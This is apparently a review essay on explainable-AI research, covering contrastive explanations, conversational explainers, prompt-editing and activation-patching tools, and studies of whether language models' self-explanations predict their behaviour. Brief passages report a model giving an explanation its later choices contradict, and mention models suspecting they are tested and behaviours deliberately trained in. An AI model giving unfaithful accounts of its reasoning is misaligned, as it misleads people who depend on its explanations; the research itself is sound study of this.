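A better test used reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The researchers scored every review by how likely a language model would be to write it if asked for a review with a given pattern. A classifier trained on these scores for the Chicago reviews did better on the other cities than one trained on words. This suggests that the scores captured something more general than one city's name. However, the scores also depend on a review's length and how predictable its wording is, so the improvement may not come from the patterns themselves.

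Qu and colleagues also report that the patterns improved people's understanding of the clues in fake reviews. But people might feel that they understood the word "Chicago" whether they had learned the advertising explanation or the lack-of-knowledge explanation. A researcher could test which explanation is right by comparing positive and negative fakes, or by giving some people a detailed map of the area around the hotel and then asking everyone to invent reviews.

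### Explaining the likely mistake

The hypotheses in these studies are the same for every reader, whereas a teacher would start from what the pupil is likely to get wrong. The system in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) takes the teacher's approach by comparing its suggestion with the answer most people would give.

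The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggested Pilates for her and noted that many people would choose resistance training.

This comparison required two models, one fitted to the choices of an expert in human movement and the other to the choices of laypeople. The system compares the two exercises on each point, using the expert model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilates scores 0.9 for flexibility and 0.4 for building muscle, while resistance training scores 0.2 and 0.8, and both score 0.3 for being a group activity. The differences are +0.7, −0.4 and 0. GPT-4 then uses these differences to write a short text explaining that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.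 It leaves out the group setting because the two exercises do not differ on it.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without help, depending on their group, and then five more alone. The suggestions were right 71.4% of the time. An ordinary explanation gave all the reasons for the suggestion without comparing it with anything.

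| Help with the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, alone | Agreed with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with the likely human answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the comparison with the likely human answer learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, by eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Their advantage over people who saw a random comparison was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so anticipating the mistake may not have mattered. A shorter text about two options may have been enough.

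The comparisons did not improve people's decisions while they had the system's help. People were right 56% of the time when shown the likely human answer and 58% with ordinary explanations, but following every suggestion would have made them right 71.4% of the time. They also relied on wrong suggestions just as often.

The design of the wrong suggestions makes this less surprising. When the system was wrong, it suggested the mistake people were most likely to make and compared it with another wrong answer. Every statement in such a comparison could be true and still support a wrong answer, because the comparison left out the right one. For example, resistance training may build more muscle than aerobics, but neither is the best choice for Natalie. Miller objects that contrastive explanations support only the system's recommendation, and in this study they did so even when it was wrong.

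Users could look up whether pilates improves flexibility more easily than they could check how much flexibility should count for Natalie, because one expert's judgement set the weights and also defined the correct answers. GPT-4 filled in the facts about each exercise, and a researcher who read all the texts found only occasional confusion about whether a person preferred to be indoors or outdoors. In a field where only specialists could notice such errors, users would have to trust the text.

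How competent people felt was not correlated with how much they learned. People who saw their own answer compared with the system's felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the likely human answer, though they learned about as much.

Buçinca and colleagues tested learning in only one task, and only immediately after people received the help. They think the method suits tasks with many possible answers. With only two labels, such as "deceptive" and "genuine", the answer to compare with is obvious, and a useful explanation would have to address the person's likely reasoning instead.

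### Teaching chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program trained only by playing against itself, may have learned things that no human expert knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from it and tested whether people could learn them. They illustrated the concepts with prototype positions, and all four top grandmasters who took part got better at solving such positions.

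Chess makes it unusually easy to tell whether a reason is true. The rules are fully known, so a strong player who doubts an idea can work out what happens after each reply, or try it in a game. AlphaZero also learned from games that it won or lost, so a pattern that made it play better reflects something about chess, though this doesn't guarantee that every concept is sound.

A reader who doubts that brand names indicate a fake review has no comparable way to check. Even in chess, the check depends on the player's skill. Grandmasters can judge a strange move by its consequences, while a beginner shown the same position might only memorise the move. Four grandmasters improved, but this doesn't show how well the method would teach weaker players.

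## Conversation as the interface, 2022 to 2026

Conversational explainers let people type questions about a model in their own words. Users of the systems in the previous section could read a reason or examine some evidence, but they mostly had no way to ask about whatever still puzzled them.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, describe interviews from 2022 in which people who make decisions strongly preferred explanations they could discuss in ordinary language. Tan, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 proposal, was part of the team that published those interviews. In most of the systems below, a language model handles the conversation, while the predictions come from a separate model. (A language model that explains its own answers raises different problems.)

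### One question, step by step

Suppose a bank's model has turned down a 30-year-old, and a loan officer types, "What if the applicant were older?" A typical conversational explainer deals with the question in four steps:

1. It parses the question. A language model reads the question along with the conversation so far, and works out that "the applicant" is the person on the screen and that the officer wants to change the age. "Older" is not a number, so the software asks how old. The officer types "45".
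2. It chooses an operation. The software has a fixed list of these, such as getting a prediction, listing the most important features, or finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision. This question matches the "what if" operation, with the age set to 45.
3. It runs the operation. Ordinary code copies the applicant's record, changes the age and runs the prediction model on the copy. In this invented case, the score rises from 0.42 to 0.55, and the model approves anyone above 0.5.
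4. It puts the result into words, telling the officer that the model would approve the same applicant at 45.

The altered record is a counterfactual input, and a slider for age would have produced the same numbers. The conversation only saves the officer from finding the right slider or chart. The altered record still has the savings and work history of a 30-year-old, so it may not resemble any real 45-year-old.

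### From grammars to tool calls

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system of this kind. Its users could ask about models that predicted diabetes, rearrest or loan default. For each dataset, the developers wrote a grammar of possible requests and trained a language model on artificial examples to translate users' questions into that grammar. The system then used templates to turn the results into sentences. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, report that its best accuracy at translating questions was 76.8%.

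People liked it anyway. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, report that most participants in the 2023 user study preferred TalkToModel and performed better with it. ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI".)

TalkToModel was weak at handling follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and got a sensible answer. The user then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and reported that the model would predict diabetes. The report was accurate for those values, but the user had asked about glucose. The reply mentioned both values, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake.

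In *SIMXAI* (October 2026), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues use this example to argue for a simpler design. SimXAI replaces the grammar, the specially trained translator and the templates with one off-the-shelf language model that can call functions. Developers give the model a written description of each function, and it selects which one to call, fills in the details from the conversation and writes the reply. The basic set has 11 functions, including one for "what if" questions. When asked the same two questions about glucose, SimXAI changed the correct value and predicted no diabetes.

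Letting a language model write the replies creates a new risk that it can misreport a result. Nguyen and colleagues checked SimXAI's answers to 71 questions against the results the functions returned. They found that 93.6% of the answers were faithful in one set of questions and 91.5% in the other. Even a faithful answer can mislead if the explanation method misrepresents the prediction model, a problem these checks do not cover.

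Barbu and colleagues avoid misreporting by never showing the results to the language model. The model chooses the functions and generates a description of the next step, and templates then display the output. This also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the model. But the model can still choose wrongly. When a user forgot to specify a patient, some of the tested models silently picked patient 0 or patient 1, so a doctor could read accurate numbers about the wrong person.

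To test SimXAI, Nguyen and colleagues built it into TalkToModel, keeping the same diabetes model and explanations. Thirty people without specialist knowledge used both this version and the original, in random order, to answer multiple-choice questions. Excluding questions they said they could not answer, they got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. They also needed fewer turns with SimXAI, an average of 10.0 compared with 12.4, and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

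The paper presents this as evidence that people understood the prediction model better, but the test was too easy to show that. Participants answered with the chat open, and some questions only required them to look something up, such as the number of features in the dataset or a value in a patient's record. SimXAI clearly made answers easier to get, but it is unknown what people would have remembered once the chat was closed.

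### Sixty conversations with an expert

Zhang and colleagues used human experts in place of software to find out how much a good conversation could achieve, before anyone put effort into building the software. Their 120 participants were students and staff at a university in Singapore.

Each participant saw five pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically. Highlights showed which parts of each picture the classifiers had relied on. For some participants the highlights came from LIME, and for others from Grad-CAM, a method that lays a coloured heatmap over the picture. Participants had to use the highlights to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the right choice was a classifier that had used both the head and the body. One of the others had relied partly on the background.

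Sixty people then typed questions about an explanation to what they believed was a computer program. The other 60 reread the explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Afterwards, everyone took the same test again.

| Highlights and activity | Right choices, before and after | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Trust in the explanations (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
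| LIME, rereading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation significantly improved all three measures, while rereading improved none. The gain in right choices was between 0.5 and 0.75 questions out of five.

The participants' questions suggest why it worked. Of the 397 they asked, 186 were about what explanation methods are or how they work, and 85 were about the basics of machine learning. Only 16 were about how to read the highlighted pictures. Several people thought a heatmap recorded the animal's body heat, and asked how anyone could measure that from a photograph. Probing the classifier would not have corrected this misunderstanding of the word "heatmap", which an expert could clear up in a sentence.

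The experts therefore gave people information that the readers never received. As in the experiments on control, it is hard to tell whether the conversation itself helped. A page of answers to common questions might have helped as much. Zhang and colleagues also chose pictures for which the better classifiers had the more sensible highlights, so participants had good reason to trust the explanations. The researchers did not test whether people would have come to trust bad explanations just as much.

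### Fluent answers and wrong advice

The main objection to conversational explainers is that fluent answers may increase people's trust without improving their understanding. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, favour explanation through conversation but give an example of this danger. A traveller tells an AI assistant about a child and a love of the outdoors, and it recommends a destination with family-friendly parks, citing both remarks as its reasons. The traveller is satisfied but can't tell whether the remarks led to the recommendation or the assistant put the reasons together afterwards.

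He et al. tested how conversation affects people who receive wrong advice. They asked 306 people to judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose the applicants so that the model was right about seven of the ten.

One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP attributions, "what if" questions and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. One of these four groups used a dashboard that presented the explanations in tabs. Another used a menu-based chat, where they clicked buttons to choose from set questions. A third used a menu-based chat that followed Miller's idea of hypothesis-driven support and steered them towards the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision.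 The last group could type anything to GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods for them.

| Help | People | Minutes | Accuracy | Agreed with the model | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 61 | 22 | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 61 | 34 | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu-based chat | 62 | 52 | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu-based chat about the person's reasons | 61 | 45 | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
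| Chat with GPT-4 | 61 | 62 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only cases where the person and the model disagreed at first. "Resisted wrong advice" is how often people who started with the right answer kept it.

All four explanation interfaces made people agree with the model significantly more often and resist wrong advice significantly less often. People who talked to GPT-4 kept a correct answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people who used the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group reached the 70% that people would have scored by following every prediction. The chat about people's own reasons did no better than the ordinary menu-based chat.

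This is serious evidence of overtrust, but it doesn't quite fit the objection. He and colleagues measured trust with three sets of questions, and the groups differed significantly on only one, which asked how understandable and predictable the system seemed. People with the dashboard or a menu-based chat scored higher on it than people who saw only the prediction, and the chats did no better than the dashboard. The GPT-4 group tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, although it gave in to wrong advice most often. Some people in that group asked GPT-4 for its own opinion of an applicant, so they may have treated its reply as a second opinion supporting the model's prediction.

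The experiment also can't show that fluency was to blame. The closest test compares the GPT-4 chat with the ordinary menu-based chat, and the difference between 11% and 23% was not significant. The researchers recruited the GPT-4 group later, as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. The model made only three mistakes, so each person had at most three opportunities to resist one.

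The paper's abstract reports that the conversational interface improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the difference in how well people thought they understood the model was not statistically significant. To measure understanding more objectively, He and colleagues compared the three features each person named as most important with the model's feature ranking according to SHAP. The GPT-4 group matched this ranking significantly less well than the other groups with explanations.

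That measure is flawed because participants named the features that had influenced their own decisions. Someone who realised that the model relied on a poor clue, and ignored that clue, would get a low score. The measure therefore captures how far people adopted the model's reasoning, not whether they knew what it was.

### Chat against a written guide or a dashboard

A fairer test of conversation would compare it with written help on the same topics. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) reported preliminary results from a 42-person pilot for a larger planned experiment.

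The task was to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the season and the time of day. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made systematic errors, such as predicting more rentals in very strong winds. All participants could see the model's predictions and a curve for each feature. They also learned the true numbers during a training phase with 16 cases, where half the model's predictions were good and half were poor. One group could ask a language model for help with the curves, and the other could consult fixed questions and answers. Neither group had this help when making the predictions that counted.

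| | Chat | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues say they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. That seems too confident. The margin of error for questions about how the model works is about 12 percentage points either way, so the chat could plausibly help people answer one more question out of eight correctly. The planned study will include a group that gets neither kind of help, a more realistic error rate and measures to get people to use the chat more.

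Both groups did better than the model, whose average error was 120.6 rentals. This fits the 2022 theory, since anyone can guess that few people cycle in a gale and correct the model accordingly. But the experiment had no group that worked without the model. People might have predicted just as well from common sense and the 16 true numbers they had already seen.

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues compared a chat with a dashboard for explaining a model that predicts heart disease. Both interfaces offered the same explanations, and each participant used both. The researchers recruited ten people with a background in healthcare and excluded five whose submissions did not meet their standards. With only five participants left, they ran no statistical tests, and the study is best read as a source of ideas for designers.

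The study's most useful observation came from asking participants which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five named the right feature. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients, which appeared on the same screen. The chat caused a different confusion for one person, who described the language model that ran the chat when asked what kind of model had made the predictions. All three people interviewed afterwards wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces.

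### When people read too much into an explanation

The five people who misread the dashboard thought a correct chart answered a question that it did not. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this kind of mistake in *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026) and built a conversational system to correct it.

They began by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. Each person looked at three explanations of why a model had given a credit-card customer a low score for a higher credit limit. One used SHAP attributions, and another gave the smallest changes that would raise the score to a target. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how the customer's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, the researchers asked which features mattered most, whether a particular feature had helped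 or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what the customer could change to reach a score of 50.

None of the explanations can answer all four questions, but people rarely noticed this. They made up plausible rules to fill the gaps:

- Four people assumed that if a feature had a negative attribution, the customer should increase it. But if the number of credit cards counts against someone, they may have too many or too few.
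- Seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important ones. A feature may appear there only because a small change to it happens to be enough.
- All nine ranked features by the shape or steepness of the ICE curves. Suppose the curve for on-time payments is steep below 80% and flat above it, and the customer pays 95% of bills on time. The steep part shows what would happen if the customer started to miss payments, but not how much the current 95% contributed to the score.

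Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people cannot judge what follows from them without knowing hidden details of how the software produced them.

Showing the interviewees all three explanations side by side did not solve the problem. Every question had an answer somewhere on the screen, but people often stuck with the explanation they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already thought. The interviewees then tried an ordinary conversational explainer, which answered each question with a suitable explanation. Many kept their earlier misreadings because nothing in the replies showed that their first conclusion was unfounded.

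The Explanation Navigator adds that missing step. It identifies what the person wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer. If it can't, the system explains why and then shows an explanation that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most, the system explains that the curve only tracks changes to one feature, then shows the SHAP attributions. To help the language model judge the limits of each method, the researchers wrote a reference entry for every explanation, covering its purpose, how software produces it and what people cannot conclude from it. The entries include mistakes from the interviews.

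They then ran an experiment with 316 people, who saw either SHAP attributions or ICE curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. The second could use a chat that pointed out an explanation's limits but did not offer another explanation. The third had the full Navigator. Both chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. The researchers then switched off the chat and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

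| Help during practice | Recognised unanswerable questions, attributions | Recognised unanswerable questions, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat about limits only | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All the differences within each column were significant. Extra caution alone doesn't explain the full Navigator's gains, even though answering "cannot tell" every time would score 100% on these questions. People who had used the full Navigator also got about 13 percentage points more of the answerable questions right than people without a chat, so they had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.

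This is the strongest evidence that conversation does more than make people feel better informed. Unlike the SimXAI participants, these people had to answer from memory. People who used the limits-only chat with SHAP attributions even rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chat did, presumably because they had learned what was missing.

In the two experiments where conversation clearly improved understanding, the human experts and the Navigator told people things that the original explanation did not contain and that the comparison groups did not get in any form. When the comparison group had a dashboard with the same explanations, or written answers on the same topics, conversation had no clear advantage. A printed list of common misreadings might therefore teach people as much as the Navigator did, but Xuan and colleagues did not test one. They also left the ordinary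 conversational explainer out of the large experiment, so the evidence that it fails to correct misreadings comes from the nine interviews.

The Navigator's lessons are also about explanations, not borrowers. Xuan and colleagues did not ask participants to approve or reject applications, so it is unknown whether the Navigator would help people resist the kind of wrong advice that participants accepted in He and colleagues' experiment.

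## Exploring language models, 2024 to 2026

Most conversational explainers use a language model to report on a separate, simpler model. The usual controls don't work well for exploring the language model itself. The 2021 experiment described each defendant by seven features, so the screen could have a control for each. A language model accepts any text, and every word, phrase or sentence in it could count as a feature. Its output is often free text too, so almost any edit to the input changes the output, and the person has to decide which changes matter. The model may also answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer from before an edit with one from after it shows little about the edit's effect.

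People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, or what would have changed that answer. But the reply is more output from the same model, and it could be wrong.

### Editing the prompt

Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Analysis of LLMs using Meaningful Counterfactuals*, describe a tool called LLM Analyzer, which makes and compares many edited versions of a text:

1. The user enters a text and a rule that sorts the model's answers into two groups. For a medical question, the rule might be whether the answer contains "nitrofurantoin", the name of an antibiotic.
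2. The tool divides the text into segments that it can remove without breaking the grammar. It can usually drop an adjective, for example, but not the subject of a sentence. The user can merge segments or suggest replacements.
3. The tool creates versions with different segments missing and sends each one to the model five times. A version's score is the share of the five answers that fit the rule.
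4. The user sorts and groups the versions in a table to see which segments raise or lower the score.

Removing whole segments avoids a weakness of LIME, which deletes random words and can leave nonsense. In a test on 5,000 sentences, 97.2% of the shortened versions were grammatical.

The paper follows an imaginary trainee doctor, Emma, who asks GPT-3.5 how to treat a urinary infection in a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant. GPT-3.5 correctly chooses nitrofurantoin. Emma thinks two facts, the stage of pregnancy and the burning when the woman urinates, should determine the answer. GPT-3.5 gets most versions of the question right when they include both facts, but there are 20 such versions that it usually gets wrong. Most of those 20 leave out part of a phrase about drinking more water and taking cranberry extract, which Emma considers much less important. She then changes "22 weeks" to "38 weeks",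 when doctors should no longer prescribe the drug. GPT-3.5 recommends it less often but still does so sometimes. Emma notices both problems only because she knows some medicine.

Cheng and colleagues gave the same case to ten people who used ChatGPT regularly but knew nothing about methods for explaining language models. Nine answered the first question correctly, and all ten got the next five right. These questions were easy, since participants had the tool open and some answers could be read off the display, such as which segment mattered most "according to the system". For the last question, they had to find a combination of segments that was enough to keep GPT-3.5's answer stable. Everyone found at least one, but some included more segments than necessary. The researchers think these participants knew too little medicine to come up with good hypotheses. The study shows that people can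 operate the tool, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the tool helps them predict or correct GPT-3.5.

The tool also needs a rule for sorting answers, which is hard to write for an open-ended request such as explaining why a patient should have a certain treatment.

Participants in 2021 also had trouble thinking of useful edits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that uses another language model to come up with them. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by a value called "max", rounds down, and adds a value called "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the two values "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only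 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had apparently relied more on the names than on the arithmetic.

CHIVE runs 5 to 15 such experiments per case, for roughly $1 to $2, and then writes an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than these explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong.

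### Moving "Paris" into the Colosseum

Editing a prompt shows which parts of the input affect the answer, but not how the model calculates it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those internal calculations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token.

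Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, present a browser tool that lets people without a technical background inspect and change activations. Their main example asks which part of the calculation leads Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome":

1. The user writes a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model completes it with "Paris".
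2. PatchLens translates every activation into the tokens it comes closest to, a technique called the logit lens. For the word "Tower" at layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.
3. The user drags this activation onto the last piece of the word "Colosseum", also at layer 20. PatchLens reruns the Colosseum prompt with the new activation in place of the old one, which researchers call activation patching.
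4. The model now completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris".

The experiment shows that changing this one activation was enough to change the answer. Reading "France" and "Paris" in the grid could not have shown that, because an activation can contain information that the model never uses. If the answer had stayed "Rome", the model would have been using information from somewhere else.

Researchers can learn little from a single patch about how the model handles landmarks in general, so they normally repeat the experiment with many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Patching also cannot show whether the model is right about where a landmark is, so the user has to know the correct location already.

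### Browsers for features and graphs

Many internal patterns do not correspond to a single token. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that splits an activation into a few active "features" from a large set. These features are patterns inside the model, unlike those of the invented three-word classifier. People or other language models label them based on the texts that activate them.

Feature labels can be misleading. In an example from *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for finding such features, a user interested in superheroes finds a promising feature, but tests show that it responds to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that what a feature means, whether the model's calculation depends on it, and whether it is useful are separate claims that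 each need their own test.

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other as a model produces a particular answer. The method in *Circuit Tracing* draws the graph from a "replacement model", in which components that are easier to interpret approximate parts of the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models. Anyone can generate and explore these graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

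The graph comes from an approximation, so users need a way to test it. Lin (2025) announced in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* that Neuronpedia's graph browser now supported steering, or strengthening or weakening a feature to see how the output changes.

No published study appears to have tested whether people who explore attribution graphs become better at predicting or correcting a language model. Studies of related tools had other aims. In the *ConceptViz* study, 12 computer science students, all with some experience of language-model research, evaluated the tool's components and usability. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave people 30 minutes to look for internal features linked to a news classifier's predictions and errors, and deliberately left the task open-ended. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2026), 190 people rated the emotion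 and clarity of steered texts in the most comprehensive study of steering with human participants. Their ratings measure whether people notice the effects of steering, but not whether steering teaches them how the model works.

### Whether looking inside helps

Lincroft and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a widely used interactive lesson on how language models are built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

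| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 13) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote their own prompts | 21 | 1 |

The true difference in correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 fewer with PatchLens to 0.3 more. PatchLens may therefore have taught people less, and it is unlikely to have taught them much more. People explored more with PatchLens but, as in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, showed no detectable gain in understanding. The test covered general facts about language models, such as that they produce one token at a time. It did not cover predicting Llama's answers, which is closer to what patching might teach.

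An earlier workshop suggests why exploring is difficult. Thirteen philosophy students used the logit lens on their own prompts. One of them wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly at several middle layers before the model finally predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might be a trace of a gender stereotype, but the student was unsure how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior" from it.

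*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used activations to warn people about a chatbot's likely personality. Each of the 80 participants wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Some then saw a chart of its predicted traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, before chatting with it.

To predict empathy, the researchers had a small Llama model answer questions under warm instructions and under cold ones, then subtracted the average activations for the cold answers from those for the warm ones. The result, b, is a direction that stands for empathy. If a is the activation at the end of a participant's instructions, the score is

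s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

This measures how far a extends in the direction of b. If each list had two numbers instead of thousands, for example, a = (3, 1) and b = (4, 3) would give (12 + 3) / 5 = 3. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

Participants' own predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. The chart made people trust the chatbot more, but it did not change how they revised their instructions. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But they compared people's predictions with the scores, not with what the chatbots said, and the scores can be wrong. When they tested the scores on instructions written to express a trait at five levels, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation for traits such as empathy, but only 34% for hallucination. People who disagreed with the chart may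 sometimes have been right, and in those cases extra trust would be a bad sign.

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that describe activations in words, with another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, in place of a human user. It read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

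This test allowed only reading. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out patching and steering because these would come too close to trying the edit and seeing what happened. They acknowledge that anyone who can try the edit should do so, but they see the test as practice for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Similar tools had done better at uncovering behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

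### Asking the model about itself

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether a model's account of an answer helps an observer predict its other answers. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer then predicts what it will say about a similar patient, for example one who is older. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

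gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises observers' accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes 0.05 / 0.20 of their errors, a gain of 25%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations contained information about how the models would behave, but left most of the observers' errors uncorrected.

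Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which that principle could not explain. For each of the ten models whose figures the paper lists in detail, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

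A person would need to try an edited input to see whether it changes a model's answer, because asking the model for such an edit may not work. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked seven models to rewrite an input so that their answer would change to a specified alternative. In many cases, the model did not give that answer when shown its own rewrite. The results also depended heavily on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation, so it is safer to test a model's explanation in a new one.

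Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues think models do, because a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, which suggests no privileged access. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct. A model's explanation might also match its later answers because the same tendencies shape both, even if the model has no access to its own calculations.

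All the observers in the experiments above were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included 28 people. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a gain this small may well be due to chance.

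Some explanations contained a rule that people could apply to the new question, while others were persuasive but irrelevant to it. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and reasoned from this that it would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can distract people from a correct first guess.

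Two language models that did a similar task gained much more from explanations than people did, about 15 and 31 percentage points on average. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because these models could decline to guess. But a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An explanation that helps another language model may therefore do little for a person.

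### A model that teaches people about itself

In these experiments, the model explained an answer once, without knowing what the reader had misunderstood. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that it should act more like a teacher. They call a method "agentic" if it has three parts:

- **Proactive help.** The model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the right question.
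- **Many turns.** The person comes to understand the model over a long conversation.
- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to help them form a better picture of the model.

Suppose a language model labels hotel reviews, and a user assumes that it treats every mention of Chicago as suspicious. An agentic explainer would detect the assumption, show the user a review that contradicts it, and then ask them to predict the labels of five new reviews.

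Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, which examines a model's internals without relying on its cooperation, for example by patching an activation. They consider inspective methods better for finding everything a model might do, and agentic ones better for teaching people what it has learned.

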